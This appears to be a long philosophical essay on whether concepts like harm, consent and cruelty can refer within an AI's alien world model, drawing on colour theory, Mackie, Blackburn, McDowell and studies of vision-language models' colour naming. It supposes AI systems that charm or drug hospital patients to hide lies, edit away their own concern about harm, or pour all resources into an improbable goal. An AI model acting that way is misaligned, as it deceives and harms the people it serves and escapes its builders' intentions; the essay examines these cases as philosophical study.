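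In the hospital, the AI might present each lie so charmingly that patients approve of it even when they know it is a lie. Rigidifying doesn't help here, because the patients are the same people as before. A dispositionalist could say that the charm is a distortion, and that under ideal conditions people would see the lie without it. But when someone paints a red door green, we don't say the door is still red because it would look red under ideal conditions, with the paint removed. The dispositionalist has to explain why a coating changes a door's color but only hides a lie's badness. McDowell's simple explanation is that the charm changes the response the lie gets, but not the response it merits.

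A variation on the hospital case is easier for dispositionalists. Suppose the AI drugs only the patients who discover a lie, and does so immediately, before they can object. The lies then upset no one, which raises the question of whether they are still disposed to. Byrne and Hilbert mention a similar puzzle about color, which comes from Kripke. If Medusa's face were yellow but instantly killed anyone who looked at it, it would never look yellow to anyone. Philosophers usually conclude that a thing can have a disposition even if something always stops it from having its effect. If so, the lies are still disposed to upset people, even though the AI always prevents it.

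### What the AI would have to model

The AI doesn't need to share any of these human responses for "harm" to refer to something in its model. On a dispositional account, reference survives only if the model includes the right observers and conditions. An AI that never feels distress or indignation could model people who do, much as the four-band machine can compute human color matches. This may or may not be enough for it to apply the concept as people do.

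On the plain reading, the observers who count are whoever is around at the time, so they are the easiest to study. On the rigidified reading, they are people as they were at some fixed date, and an AI that keeps updating its model of human psychology with the latest data could lose track of them. Once everyone had taken the drug, interviews alone might not reveal what people used to mind, so the AI would need old records or a model it had saved. On the merits reading, even a perfect record of every human response isn't enough, because the AI also has to represent what the lies deprive people of and whether that is a reason to object. An AI could predict behavior very well without having any variable for what people have reason to do.

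Ideal conditions are also difficult to model. Hardly anyone has ever responded to a lie under them, so the AI would have to predict how people would respond in situations they have never been in. People might also disagree even under ideal conditions, which Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes as a recurring problem for such theories. If people do disagree, defenders of these theories have to say whose response counts, or whether different people have different values.

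For the concept of a person, it is hard even to say who the observers are. Suppose that something is a person if normal observers would regard it as one under good conditions. Only something with a mind can regard anything as a person, so we have to assume that some beings have minds before we can use this account to determine who is a person. Yates discusses a similar problem, raised by Alex Byrne, for the theory that someone has a belief if a suitable interpreter would say that they have it. We would also have to decide which observers are normal. For color, Wright uses the judgments of people who are statistically normal. If we did the same for persons, and if AI systems counted as observers and came to outnumber humans, then on the plain reading of "statistically normal" the AI systems' responses would determine whether humans are persons.

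## If value is projected by the mind, is anything left to refer to?

A dispositionalist who can't say which observers count still thinks harm exists in the world, as the power of some events to affect people. A projectivist thinks people supply the quality themselves and then seem to find it in the event. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that the mind has a "great propensity to spread itself on external objects". Hume thought that when one billiard ball hits another and the second rolls away, we see two events but nothing that forces one to follow the other. He argued that our sense of necessity comes from our habit of expecting the second event after the first. He also used color as a metaphor for value, writing of the mind "gilding or staining" objects with colors borrowed from sentiment.

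### A red spot on the photographer's face

Boghossian and Velleman take the projection metaphor literally. In *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, they reject dispositionalism and defend projectivism about color, mainly on the evidence of after-images. Suppose that a camera flash leaves you seeing a red spot over the photographer's face. The spot appears in front of the face, but it doesn't look like something that is really there, so you aren't fooled. They think we can describe this only by saying that you have a visual field with colored regions. The spot is like a coffee stain on a photograph, which covers part of the picture without depicting anything there.

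The spot is the same red that fire hydrants seem to be. Anyone who can recognize a red hydrant can name the spot's color without learning a second meaning of "red". So Boghossian and Velleman conclude that when you look at a hydrant, a region of your visual field is red, and you experience that redness as belonging to the hydrant. Otherwise, you would seem to see the hydrant through a veil of color.

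On this view redness exists, but hydrants don't have it, and everyone who calls a hydrant red says something false. Byrne and Hilbert would object that an experience can represent red without anything in the mind being red. An after-image might be a mild illusion of a red patch. Boghossian and Velleman reply that there is no illusion, but it's hard to be sure. The lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal to people who know they are equal, so an experience can be inaccurate even when it fools no one.

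Boghossian and Velleman are happy for people to keep calling hydrants red. They think color talk is false but useful, like talk of the sun rising. A farmer who believes that the sun circles the Earth will still plant crops in the right places. Boghossian and Velleman also explain why some false color statements count as correct. If we know how a thing looks in daylight, we can usually work out how it will look in other conditions, such as in the dark, where everything looks black. We can't do the reverse, so we call the daylight color the real one. The convention fails when two things both look green in daylight but one looks brown under a light bulb. When Boghossian and Velleman asked a vision scientist why people think most opaque objects have a real color, the scientist questioned whether people do think that.

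If they are right, the four-band machine isn't missing any fact about surfaces when it has no entry for red.

### What Jane adds to the cat

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism* treats projectivism as an account of what causes moral experience. It gives the example of Jane, who sees two youths hurting a cat and thinks this is impermissible. The youths and the howling cat are real, and Jane perceives them. According to a projectivist, the wrongness she seems to perceive comes from her own reaction, such as anger.

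That doesn't make her judgment false. Fear can make a dog look menacing, but the dog may really be dangerous. So even a moral realist can accept a projectivist account of moral experience, and Egan (2009) develops a form of projectivism on which people are not systematically mistaken. To find out whether "wrong" refers to anything, we also need to know what Jane means by it. On J. L. Mackie's view, she is making a claim that is never true, while on Simon Blackburn's, she is expressing an attitude.

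### Mackie's argument from queerness

Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) contains the argument from queerness, where "queer" means strange. *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a Harvard lecture handout, sets out the usual interpretation:

1. If moral values existed, they would have to be objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
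3. So moral values don't exist.

The handout compares this to the case against phlogiston. Phlogiston would have to be something that all flammable things store and release when they burn. Nothing fits that description, so there is no phlogiston.

An objectively prescriptive value would have a demand built into it, regardless of what anyone wanted. Mackie illustrated this with Plato's Form of the Good, which moves anyone who knows it to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that another of his illustrations suggests a weaker property, one that demands action but may not motivate anyone. If values were like Plato's Form, an AI that learned that hurting people was wrong would want to stop, and its builders would only have to give it an accurate world model. If values only demanded action, the AI could recognize them without being motivated to act on them.

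Mackie supported the second premise by arguing that such properties would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. *The Argument from Queerness* explains that the objection is to a kind of strangeness with no counterpart in the scientific picture of the world. Quarks and black holes are strange too, but they are part of that picture, so strangeness alone proves little. The paper also describes a puzzle about how values depend on ordinary facts. Two acts of cruelty that are alike in every other way can't differ in whether they are wrong. But if wrongness is a further property that the other facts don't logically entail, it is hard to see what stops them from differing.

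One reply is that we already accept demands that don't depend on what we want. An astronomer with overwhelming evidence that a comet will miss the Earth ought to believe it, even if a collision would make her famous. If these demands of evidence and logic are objective, Mackie's second premise is false. But they may be the only objective demands. An AI could meet all of them and still not care about harm, so this reply could refute the premise without giving the AI any reason to be kind.

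The first premise, that ordinary moral language presupposes objectivity, may be the weaker one. It is a claim about what people mean, and Mackie explained the presupposition by our "tendency to read our feelings into their objects". *Patterns of objectification* suggests that this explanation might support an error theory without the argument from queerness. But Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that Mackie never accepted the conclusion above. Berker counts 46 places in the first chapter where Mackie says there are no objective values, and none where he says there are no moral values. On Berker's reading, Mackie thought that moral values exist but depend on human concerns, and that people are wrong only about their objectivity. This would explain why Mackie spent the second half of the book working out which acts are right. "Error theory" now usually means the stronger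 view that there are no moral values.

### An AI that believes the error theory

On the stronger view, an AI whose model had no variable for harm wouldn't be missing anything. People would still break their legs and have their savings stolen, but nobody's life would go worse in a way that objectively mattered. The AI could learn exactly what a patient had understood and agreed to, but not that the agreement made the surgery permissible, because no act has the property of being permissible. It could also represent beings that remember and plan, but none of them could be wronged.

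An AI that accepted the error theory would lose its guidance, but it wouldn't follow that the AI may do as it likes. According to the handout, if there are no moral properties, then nothing is permissible either. "It is not the case that tormenting cats is wrong" would be true, but so would "It is not the case that tormenting cats is permitted."

If an AI concluded that "harm" refers to nothing, it could discard the goal of preventing harm or replace it with one that does refer to something, such as preventing pain and injury. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, reads Mackie as a reformer of moral concepts. But somebody would have to choose the replacement, and the old concept can't settle the choice if it never applied to anything. A goal of preventing pain, for example, would not cover a betrayal that nobody discovers.

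The AI could instead treat harm as a useful fiction, as Boghossian and Velleman treat color. But the fiction of sunrise is useful because it helps ordinary people predict things, and an AI with an accurate model can predict them without it. The AI would need the fiction of harm only to guide its actions, and then its builders would have to specify what counts as harm in cases nobody has thought about. Sherlock Holmes lives on Baker Street because Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that he does, but nobody has written down whether a lie told to a contented patient counts as harm in the fiction.

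### Truth without a moral property

The speakers in Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* include a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist. The realist begins with what seems most obvious about ethics, that some views are right. Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts, and early expressivists willingly denied that any moral view is right. A. J. Ayer, for example, held that "stealing is wrong" expresses nothing that could be true or false (Bex-Priestley 2018). Blackburn agrees that the judgment expresses an attitude but wants to keep the ordinary ways of talking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls quasi-realism a program for earning the right to talk like a realist, even if "Stealing is wrong" means no more than "Stealing: Boo!"

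The word "true" is the easiest for a quasi-realist to justify using. If "It's true that stealing is wrong" just repeats that stealing is wrong, then anyone who disapproves of stealing can say it. Blackburn can also make sense of the claim that tormenting cats would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Someone who says this expresses disapproval of tormenting cats that extends to imagined situations in which people approve. So a quasi-realist can say that the lies in the drugged hospital are still harmful, without rigidifying anything. And someone who says "I might be wrong about this" allows that they might change their attitude if they were better informed or more sympathetic.

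The standard objection comes from Peter Geach, who drew on the logician Gottlob Frege. It concerns arguments like this one:

1. Tormenting the cat is wrong.
2. If tormenting the cat is wrong, then getting your little brother to torment it is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to torment it is wrong.

You can accept the second line without disapproving of tormenting the cat, since it says only what follows if tormenting the cat is wrong. So "tormenting the cat is wrong" doesn't express disapproval there. The argument is plainly valid, but it wouldn't be if those words expressed disapproval in the first line. Their meaning would then change between the lines, as "bank" does in an argument that uses it first for a riverside and then for a lender.

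In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn replies that the second line expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of tormenting the cat while tolerating getting your brother to do it. Anyone who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third has the combination they disapprove of. Critics answer that such a person hasn't made a logical error, just as a man who disapproves of hypocrisy and is a hypocrite has a bad character but hasn't contradicted himself.

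Blackburn later proposed revising the relation between logic and truth to deal with such arguments. *Minimalism and quasi-realism* replies that there is a simpler solution. If calling a sentence true only repeats it, we can say that moral sentences are true or false like any others, and the problem with "if" never arises. But then it's unclear how moral sentences differ from descriptions of the world, and projectivism needs a difference because it says that we project wrongness but not the shape of a cat. Quasi-realists therefore need an account of truth that covers moral judgments but still lets them distinguish projecting from describing.

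### Describing disapproval and disapproving

Suppose an AI predicts exactly who will disapprove of tormenting a cat, how strongly, and what they will do about it. A quasi-realist would say it still hasn't judged that tormenting the cat is wrong. To do that, it would have to disapprove, or at least be in some state that plays the same role in its choices. The AI would lack a motive rather than information, so no translation between world models could supply what is missing. Natural latents and de Blanc's maps relate what two models predict, but disapproval isn't a prediction.

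For a quasi-realist, whether "wrong" refers to anything is partly a moral question. Someone who disapproves of cruelty can say that "wrong" refers to wrongness, in the same undemanding sense in which they call their judgment true. An AI without attitudes can only report that people talk this way. An AI with attitudes of its own, even terrible ones, can talk this way too. It could say that lying to patients is fine, that this is true, and that it would be true whatever patients thought. We would call the AI wrong, and a quasi-realist would say we were right to, but we would be expressing disapproval rather than identifying a fact missing from its model.

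David Lewis thought Blackburn's quasi-realism was a kind of fictionalism, since someone who talks like a realist without being one must be making believe. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks Blackburn's writings make it clear that he isn't proposing make-believe. The dispute matters for AI because an AI could join in moral talk without caring about anything if that talk is a fiction. If Blackburn is right, however, an AI that calls cruelty wrong without being against it is either insincere or only repeating what people say.

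### Making ghosts happy

Wentworth's example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy is a simpler form of the error theorist's problem. *The Pointers Problem* calls it a type error, a question asked of the wrong kind of thing, to ask whether such values are "actually satisfied" outside the person's own model. Even so, an AI has to decide how to handle these values.

Suppose the person's utility is F + G, where F measures how well their family is doing and G measures how happy the ghosts are. If the AI treats G as undefined, then F + G is undefined too, and the AI can't rank a healthy family above a sick one. If it sets G to zero in every outcome, it ranks outcomes only by how well the family is doing. That seems sensible for a person who also cares about their family.

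But if G is the whole goal, every action scores zero once the AI is certain there are no ghosts. If it thinks there is one chance in a million that ghosts exist, every action still ties in the other 999,999 cases, so the one remaining case determines what it does. It might devote all its resources to appeasing ghosts it is almost sure don't exist. The diamond-maximizing agent that could believe only in classical atoms behaves in much the same way. An AI that was told to pursue objective value and then found the error theory overwhelmingly likely might also do this, acting on whichever theory of objective value it couldn't quite rule out.

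In the forum discussion *Which values are stable under ontology*, one commenter argues that such discoveries don't change anyone's values. A child who comes home to find that there is no cake still values cake. Another commenter replies with the example of a robot that values only pleasure, then learns that nothing in its universe can have experiences. The robot has no other values to guide it. The first commenter agrees that the universe is worthless to such a robot. Both are right about their own examples, but people who build an AI to help them will want it to do more than conclude that the universe is worthless.

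### Rescuing a goal

Arbital proposes a general solution, which is that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that other thing. The article calls this "rescuing the utility function."

The concept of heat survives learning that heat is the motion of particles, because that motion melts ice and passes from hot things to cold ones, as we thought heat did. If we valued warmth before, we can go on valuing warm summers. But if people had treated the heat of a fire and the heat of chili peppers as one valuable thing, they might have to choose what to value now. Arbital suggests asking what we would have valued if we had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told us to be upset about it.

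Suppose people had adopted the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and had decided that the fluid itself was precious. There is no such fluid. The nearest thing to it might be electricity, but nobody who loved warmth would want to love electricity instead. Arbital recommends going back to the feelings people had before they adopted the theory and attaching those to the world as it is. It recommends the same for someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants and then stopped believing in God, rather than looking for the next most godlike being.

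The ghosts have no near substitute either, and a search for one could go badly wrong. If the person judges how happy the ghosts are by how quiet the house is at night, the thing in the AI's model that best matches their evidence is probably the condition of the floorboards. A map like de Blanc's, which matches states by what they predict, could turn "the ghosts are happy" into "the floorboards are dry", and the AI would start repairing the floor. If the AI instead looked at the feelings behind the belief, it might find that the person misses their grandmother and wants to do right by her, and it could help them carry out her wishes. But people can disagree about which feelings lay behind a belief, and the person may never have separated their love for their grandmother from their belief that she was still in the house.

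Undoing past conclusions can also lose something valuable. Arbital notes that Christian theology was important in turning people against slavery. If people came to regard everyone as a person with equal standing partly because they believed in equal souls, an AI that undid every conclusion based on a false belief might undo that one too. The principle of consent is easier to preserve. For example, Alice might believe that property should change hands only by consent, then worry because property is made of atoms and her body keeps exchanging oxygen with the air. Her principle never depended on a mistake about atoms, so she can keep it unchanged and stop worrying about the oxygen.

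### Is the demand part of the concept?

Harm looks like heat, which turned out to exist, if we think of broken legs, but like caloric, which didn't, if we think of objective demands. Broken legs still hurt and keep people from working even if Mackie is right that harm has no built-in demand that we prevent it. By Johnston's test, whether harm exists without that demand depends on whether our belief in the demand is core or peripheral to the concept. If we are as tolerant about harm as Johnston was about color, we can say that harm exists but doesn't move every possible mind to prevent it. The error theorist must say that dropping the demand changes the subject.

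Arbital favors tolerance. It says that people who hear of a rightness that compels every intelligent being are often attracted to the idea, but that a hunter-gatherer who had never discussed ethics wouldn't have been committed to it. Mackie, as Berker reads him, could accept most of this, since he thinks morality survives the loss of objectivity. Tolerance seems the more plausible view of harm. People who learn that a psychopath is unmoved by someone's broken leg don't usually conclude that the leg wasn't a harm.

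But it is easier to be tolerant about a word than about a goal. We can agree to call something "red" for convenience, whereas Arbital is telling us what to go on caring about. Its advice is a claim about what we should do, and a thorough error theorist will say that such claims are never true. Arbital admits that its argument is circular but replies that it is at least consistent. The error theorist can't consistently tell us that we should stop caring either, since that is also a claim about what we should do.

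Someone can stop caring without being inconsistent, but people are partly protected from this because they can't rewrite their own minds. Someone who decides that nothing matters will still wince at a broken leg and may be talked out of that view. An AI that could edit its own goals might delete its concern about harm completely. Arguments for caring about harm would then persuade it no more than arguments for valuing paperclips persuade us.

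## Must an AI share the human response to apply the concept?

An AI that had deleted its concern about harm might still need to know what people count as harmful, if only to predict what they will do. Recognizing what people value and caring about it seem to be separate abilities, since swindlers keep track of what their victims have agreed to without respecting it. But McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that someone who doesn't share the concern behind a value word may be unable to tell which new cases it applies to. If he is right, an AI that didn't care about cruelty might not be able to recognize it.

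### What do cruel acts have in common?

It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease a sensitive person or forget to invite someone to a party. A spinal tap is painful but isn't cruel. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes the philosopher Margaret Little, who takes these examples to show that we can't say what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. In an example from Simon Kirchin, refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it might be cruel. Refusing can be kind if the chocolate might rot her teeth, but if someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing it may be kinder. We could keep adding details like these indefinitely.

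Philosophers call a value concept shapeless if the things it applies to have nothing in common that we can describe in neutral terms, meaning terms that don't evaluate anything. McDowell's opponents thought that calling an act cruel involves detecting some neutral feature of it and having an attitude toward that feature. If cruel acts share no neutral feature, there is no such feature to detect. McDowell claimed only that cruel acts might share no neutral feature. Two acts that are alike in every neutral respect must be equally cruel, but it doesn't follow that all cruel acts are alike in some neutral respect.

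Debbie Roberts gives a reason to think value concepts are shapeless. If cruel acts shared a neutral feature, an outsider could learn to spot it and apply "cruel" exactly as we do, without engaging with the evaluations we make with the word. Roberts finds this implausible and suggests that outsiders would fail because there is no such feature. An AI that learned the word from examples and had no feelings about cruelty would be such an outsider.

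How worrying this is depends on what shapelessness means. Väyrynen distinguishes a claim about meaning, that understanding the word "cruel" doesn't tell anyone which neutral features make an act cruel, from a claim about the acts, that no neutral pattern unites them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that even if the claim about meaning is true, someone who already knew which acts were cruel might still discover a pattern in them. An AI that learns from labeled examples does roughly this, so only the claim about the acts is a problem for it. According to the encyclopedia, we can't settle that claim just by thinking about moral concepts or studying moral words.

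Väyrynen also doubts that the problem is special to values. Philosophers have had trouble defining even "horse" and "red" in independent terms. Colors show no simple pattern when described only in terms of physics, but they do when the description includes human eyes. Cruelty may be similar. A list of bodily movements won't show what kicking a dog has in common with leaving someone off a guest list, but a description that includes what the victim felt and what the other person knew might.

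A defender of McDowell could reply that these additions aren't enough, because a dentist also knows that the patient will feel pain. To distinguish the dentist from the bully, we may have to say that the patient has good reason to put up with the pain, and "good reason" isn't a neutral term.

### Learning from a few examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a neutral pattern. They start from how neutral facts change our judgments. For example, we learn that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we hear that breaking it saved a life and decide it was right. When we hear that many more people died as a result, we change our minds again.

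Their main argument, as Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, is about learning:

1. People learn a concept from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that they have picked up on something the new cases share with the old ones.
4. So the cases do share something, although it may be too complicated for anyone to state.

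The shared feature can be a set of alternatives. Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common but resemble one another in different ways, like members of a family. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games then share the property of having at least one of the features behind these resemblances.

Tsu collects several objections. Jay Garfield argues that people could learn only a short, clear pattern, and nobody has stated one for games. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people recognize a robin as a bird faster than they recognize a penguin as one, which suggests they compare things with typical examples rather than check for a feature all birds share. John Horty thinks that competence with a concept consists of knowing rules of thumb and their exceptions. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will infer that Tweety flies, but will take it back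 on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

These objections may refute the claim that we learn concepts by finding a feature common to every case, but they pose little problem for an AI learning a concept. Image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs by adjusting millions of numbers, and nobody can state the pattern they use as a short rule. A machine can also compare new cases with typical ones or learn a rule with exceptions. Tsu mentions that people apply "jade" consistently to two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions. An outsider could learn the word by learning to recognize both.

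McDowell's objection is more serious. Perhaps cruel acts seem alike to us only because we respond to them in the same way, and we learned the word "cruel" by coming to share that response. In Tsu's example, an adult puts on a colorful costume and dances for their elderly parents, which people in China may see as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several of these dances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why they are pious. The foreigner would recognize the next dance but might not see that giving up a job to nurse a parent belongs in the same category.

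Foreigners can learn about filial piety by studying the people who value it, and an AI can study human responses too. Even if the pattern is in our responses, it is still part of the world. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right that there is something to learn, as long as the facts to learn from include facts about people. But they don't show that a learner unlike us would pick up the right pattern. McDowell thought that even someone learning to continue a series of numbers relies on inclinations acquired in training, since the examples alone don't determine the next step.

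Surfaces A, B and D from the four-band example show how this could go wrong. Suppose we tell the four-band machine that A is "ochre" and D isn't. It could conclude that ochre things have a b2 of 0.3, as A does and D doesn't. Or it could conclude that in ochre things b2 and b3 add up to 0.9, which is also true of A and false of D. Both rules fit everything we have told it. B looks exactly like A to people, but the machine would classify it as ochre only under the second rule.

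A child who learned "ochre" from the same two surfaces couldn't make that mistake, because human eyes don't detect b2 separately. Having human eyes gives the child fewer wrong guesses to unlearn, but no extra information. The machine can learn the same rule from more examples or from a list of the human weights. Sharing a response to cruelty might help in the same way, by making some generalizations feel absurd before anyone has to rule them out. An AI without the response would need more evidence, and might not get that evidence for situations that no human has judged.

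### What blind people know about color

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested what people born blind know about color, and its results are almost the reverse of what John Locke expected. Locke thought that people born blind could learn isolated facts about color, such as that marigolds are yellow, but couldn't understand color.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. Participants ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and color. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except color. Yet color was the easiest of the visual features for sighted people to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering what others told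 them, they should have known color especially well. Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people infer much of what they know from an animal's kind and habitat. This works well for texture, since a mammal probably has fur, but it doesn't reveal the fur's color.

A second study by the group, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), was about the colors of objects. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But they reasoned about color in much the same way. Both blind and sighted participants thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same color than two cars were. They also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colors they do. For example, a stop sign's color serves a purpose, whereas a car's usually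 doesn't.

People who have never had a color experience can understand how color works in the world, even where they lack particular facts about it. They can't identify the color of an unfamiliar paint chip on their own because they have no way to detect it, but a phone app that reads colors aloud can give them one.

These results don't carry over directly to an AI with alien categories. Blind people grow up among sighted people, talk to them every day and share nearly everything else with them, including the interests that make it worth knowing whether a banana is ripe. An AI might lack both the human response and those interests.

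### Relying on other people's expertise

Knowing less about a color doesn't prevent someone from referring to it. A blind person's "red" refers to red, even if they are wrong about the color of stop signs, because they rely on people who can tell which things are red and would accept a correction from them. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms for the same reason. Philosophers call this reliance deference, and Putnam called the arrangement behind it the division of linguistic labor.

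Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still refer to elms by deferring to people who could. An AI that had never felt distress could refer to harm in the same way, but deference would do little to help it apply the concept, just as it would have done little to help Putnam pick out the elms in a forest.

It is also unclear whom to defer to about values. Jewelers can test gold, and people with normal vision can check a color, but we have no agreed experts on harm. Rast (2017) draws on Putnam in *Value Disagreement and Two Aspects of Meaning* to explain how people can settle disputes about the meaning of value words by appealing to existing social practices. An AI could consult those practices too, but this helps less when the practices conflict or when the AI has influenced them.

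Deference also has to end with someone who can judge for themselves. Most people can rely on jewelers to identify gold because jewelers test it themselves. Suppose people get used to asking an AI whether something is harmful, while the AI bases its answers on what people say. If nobody judges cases independently any more, people will repeat the AI's mistakes, and the AI will treat those mistakes as human opinion.

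### How AI systems handle color

Color lets us measure how well a system without human eyes applies a human concept. But applying the concept could mean naming typical colors, sorting unfamiliar samples as people do, or predicting how a particular observer will see a sample. AI performance has varied widely across these tasks.

Vision-language models match human color naming best on typical colors. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models that take images and answer in words, using 330 colored chips from a classic study of color words across languages. On the 111 chips with the most typical colors, the models gave the same answer as people 83% to 100% of the time. On all 330, they matched the predictions of two mathematical models of human color naming only 64% to 83% of the time. GLM4.1V fell from 100% on the typical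 chips to about 77% on the full set. Some of this drop may not reflect errors by the models, since people also disagree about colors near the boundary between blue and green.

In a larger test, Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed the models 957 colors and asked 100 times what they would call each one. The 21 color terms that all the models used made up about two-thirds of the answers. GLM4.1V called a wide range of shades "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". Qwen2.5's finer vocabulary was less consistent. Only two of its color names were its answer all 100 times for at least one color, compared with 24 of GLM4.1V's.

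A system can also organize colors as people do without naming them. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) studied eleven vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Their human standard, drawn from a survey of 2,496 people, has 86 overlapping categories, so a color can be partly red and partly dark red. They checked whether pairs of colors that differ more by this standard also get more different numbers from the encoder. A score of 1 would mean the encoder ranked all the pairs, by how different their colors are, in the same order as the human standard.

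The best encoders were two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, without captions or labels. They scored 0.67, and the next best encoder scored 0.58. Their lead grew when Igali and Shamoi corrected for how much of the order any system would get right by tracking ordinary color distance. The five encoders that learned by matching pictures to text scored between 0.44 and 0.56. So human words don't seem to be necessary for a humanlike arrangement of colors, and they may not even help. But Igali and Shamoi warn that the encoders also differ in training data and size, and they cite a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP, a model that learned from captions, came closest to people's judgments of how similar colors are.

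An encoder may contain this information without using it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information to behave reliably, and the state helps produce the behavior. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but someone who uses the map to find a street isn't representing the ink. Likewise, the four-band machine's readings carry information about human colors before the machine uses that information.

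CLIP can have information about color and still often fail to use it when matching color words to images. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested which color word CLIP matched to a simple shape on a plain background. If the shape was white, gray or black and the background was colored, CLIP chose the background color more than 99% of the time. They also showed it color words in ink of a different color, such as "green" in red letters. CLIP chose the written word in 81% of the images and the ink color in 17%. People find naming the ink color slow and annoying, but they usually get it right because they can distinguish a word's color from its meaning.

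### Yellow tractors and hidden numbers

Some color judgments depend on a shared culture. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, used a board game in which players match words to a grid of 480 colors. They asked 325 people to choose colors for words from a list of 100, then compared their choices with those of 162 models similar to CLIP. The models did well with foods and plants, and like people, they chose an idealized color over the exact shade of the real thing. They did much worse with abstract and subjective words and with pop culture, and often defaulted to blue. The human participants, mostly Spanish speakers, overwhelmingly chose yellow for "tractor" because of a popular song, although real tractors are often red or green.

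The models match human answers where the answer is visible in pictures of the object and fail where it depends on having lived among the people who give it, as McDowell's account would predict. But choosing a color for "tractor" is a matter of association. People who choose yellow because of the song don't believe that tractors are yellow by definition, so a model could fail this test and still apply the word "yellow" correctly. Models trained on more carefully selected data did better, so at least part of the gap comes from their training data.

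Predicting what a particular observer will see has proved harder still. In *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025), Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues used the Ishihara test for color blindness, which hides numbers in patterns of colored dots. On one plate, people with normal vision see an 8 and people with red-green color blindness see a 3. All six models could explain the test's purpose and describe the types of color blindness. The researchers then told each model that it had a certain type of vision and asked which number it saw.

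GPT-4o gave the right number on 90.5% of the plates when it had to answer as someone with normal vision. When the models had to answer as someone with red-green color blindness, none of them got more than 24% right. They mostly gave the number that a person with normal vision would see, another wrong number or no answer. Describing the condition or including a worked example made little difference. GPT-4o also fell to 71% when it had to answer as someone with a rare blue-yellow deficiency, which doesn't change the numbers people see on these plates. The mention of a deficiency seems to have changed GPT-4o's answers, but not to match what someone with that deficiency would see.

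These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do in late 2026. A current AI agent could also write a program that simulates color-blind vision, then read the number in the altered image. The four-band machine works out what people see in a similar way, and it could do the same for an unusual observer by changing the weights. The experiment still shows that a system can accurately describe a way of seeing but be unable to say what someone who sees that way would see.

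### Which of these abilities does a value concept need?

An AI must recognize typical cases of harm, but doing so shows little about whether it can apply the concept. Any system trained on a little news coverage will classify broken legs and stolen pensions as harms. People worry about unusual cases, including situations that only a powerful AI could bring about, like the drugged hospital, so an AI must also classify new cases correctly. If harm is like color in this respect, a high score on familiar examples will overstate how well the AI classifies new ones.

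For consent, the AI also has to predict how things look to a particular person. A surgeon needs to know whether this patient understood the risks, even if most patients would have. Harm often depends on the individual too, since the same joke can amuse one person and humiliate another. An AI might be able to explain dementia but still answer every question about a patient as if their memory were normal. This is the mistake the models made with the Ishihara plates, and it could lead the AI to accept a signature from someone who couldn't follow the conversation.

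For the concept of a person, the most important ability is probably judging whether it applies to new cases. We want to know whether chimpanzees, newborns or AI systems are persons, and people disagree. We can score a machine's color judgments against the majority's, but a machine that matched the majority perfectly about persons might just be repeating a common error.

None of these abilities requires an AI to feel what people feel. The color evidence suggests that a system without the human response can learn much about applying a concept from examples, from studying people and from their corrections. McDowell could accept this and say that the AI has learned only to predict what we call cruel. If our responses can be mistaken, predicting them isn't the same as knowing which acts are cruel. This is a fair objection, but people who share the response face the same difficulty, because feeling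 horrified by an act doesn't prove that it is cruel.

### Why today's systems are a weak test

The systems in these experiments learned from material that people had already sorted, so they haven't dropped human categories. Even text-only models pick up some of the structure of color. Patel and Pavlick (2022) found that a large one could learn from a few examples to match color names to numerical color codes. But people wrote the text it had read, and they described red apples and blue skies. Similarly, if a model uses "cruel" correctly after reading millions of pages by people who care about cruelty, this shows that their usage contains a learnable pattern, but not that a mind with different interests would notice the pattern in the acts themselves.

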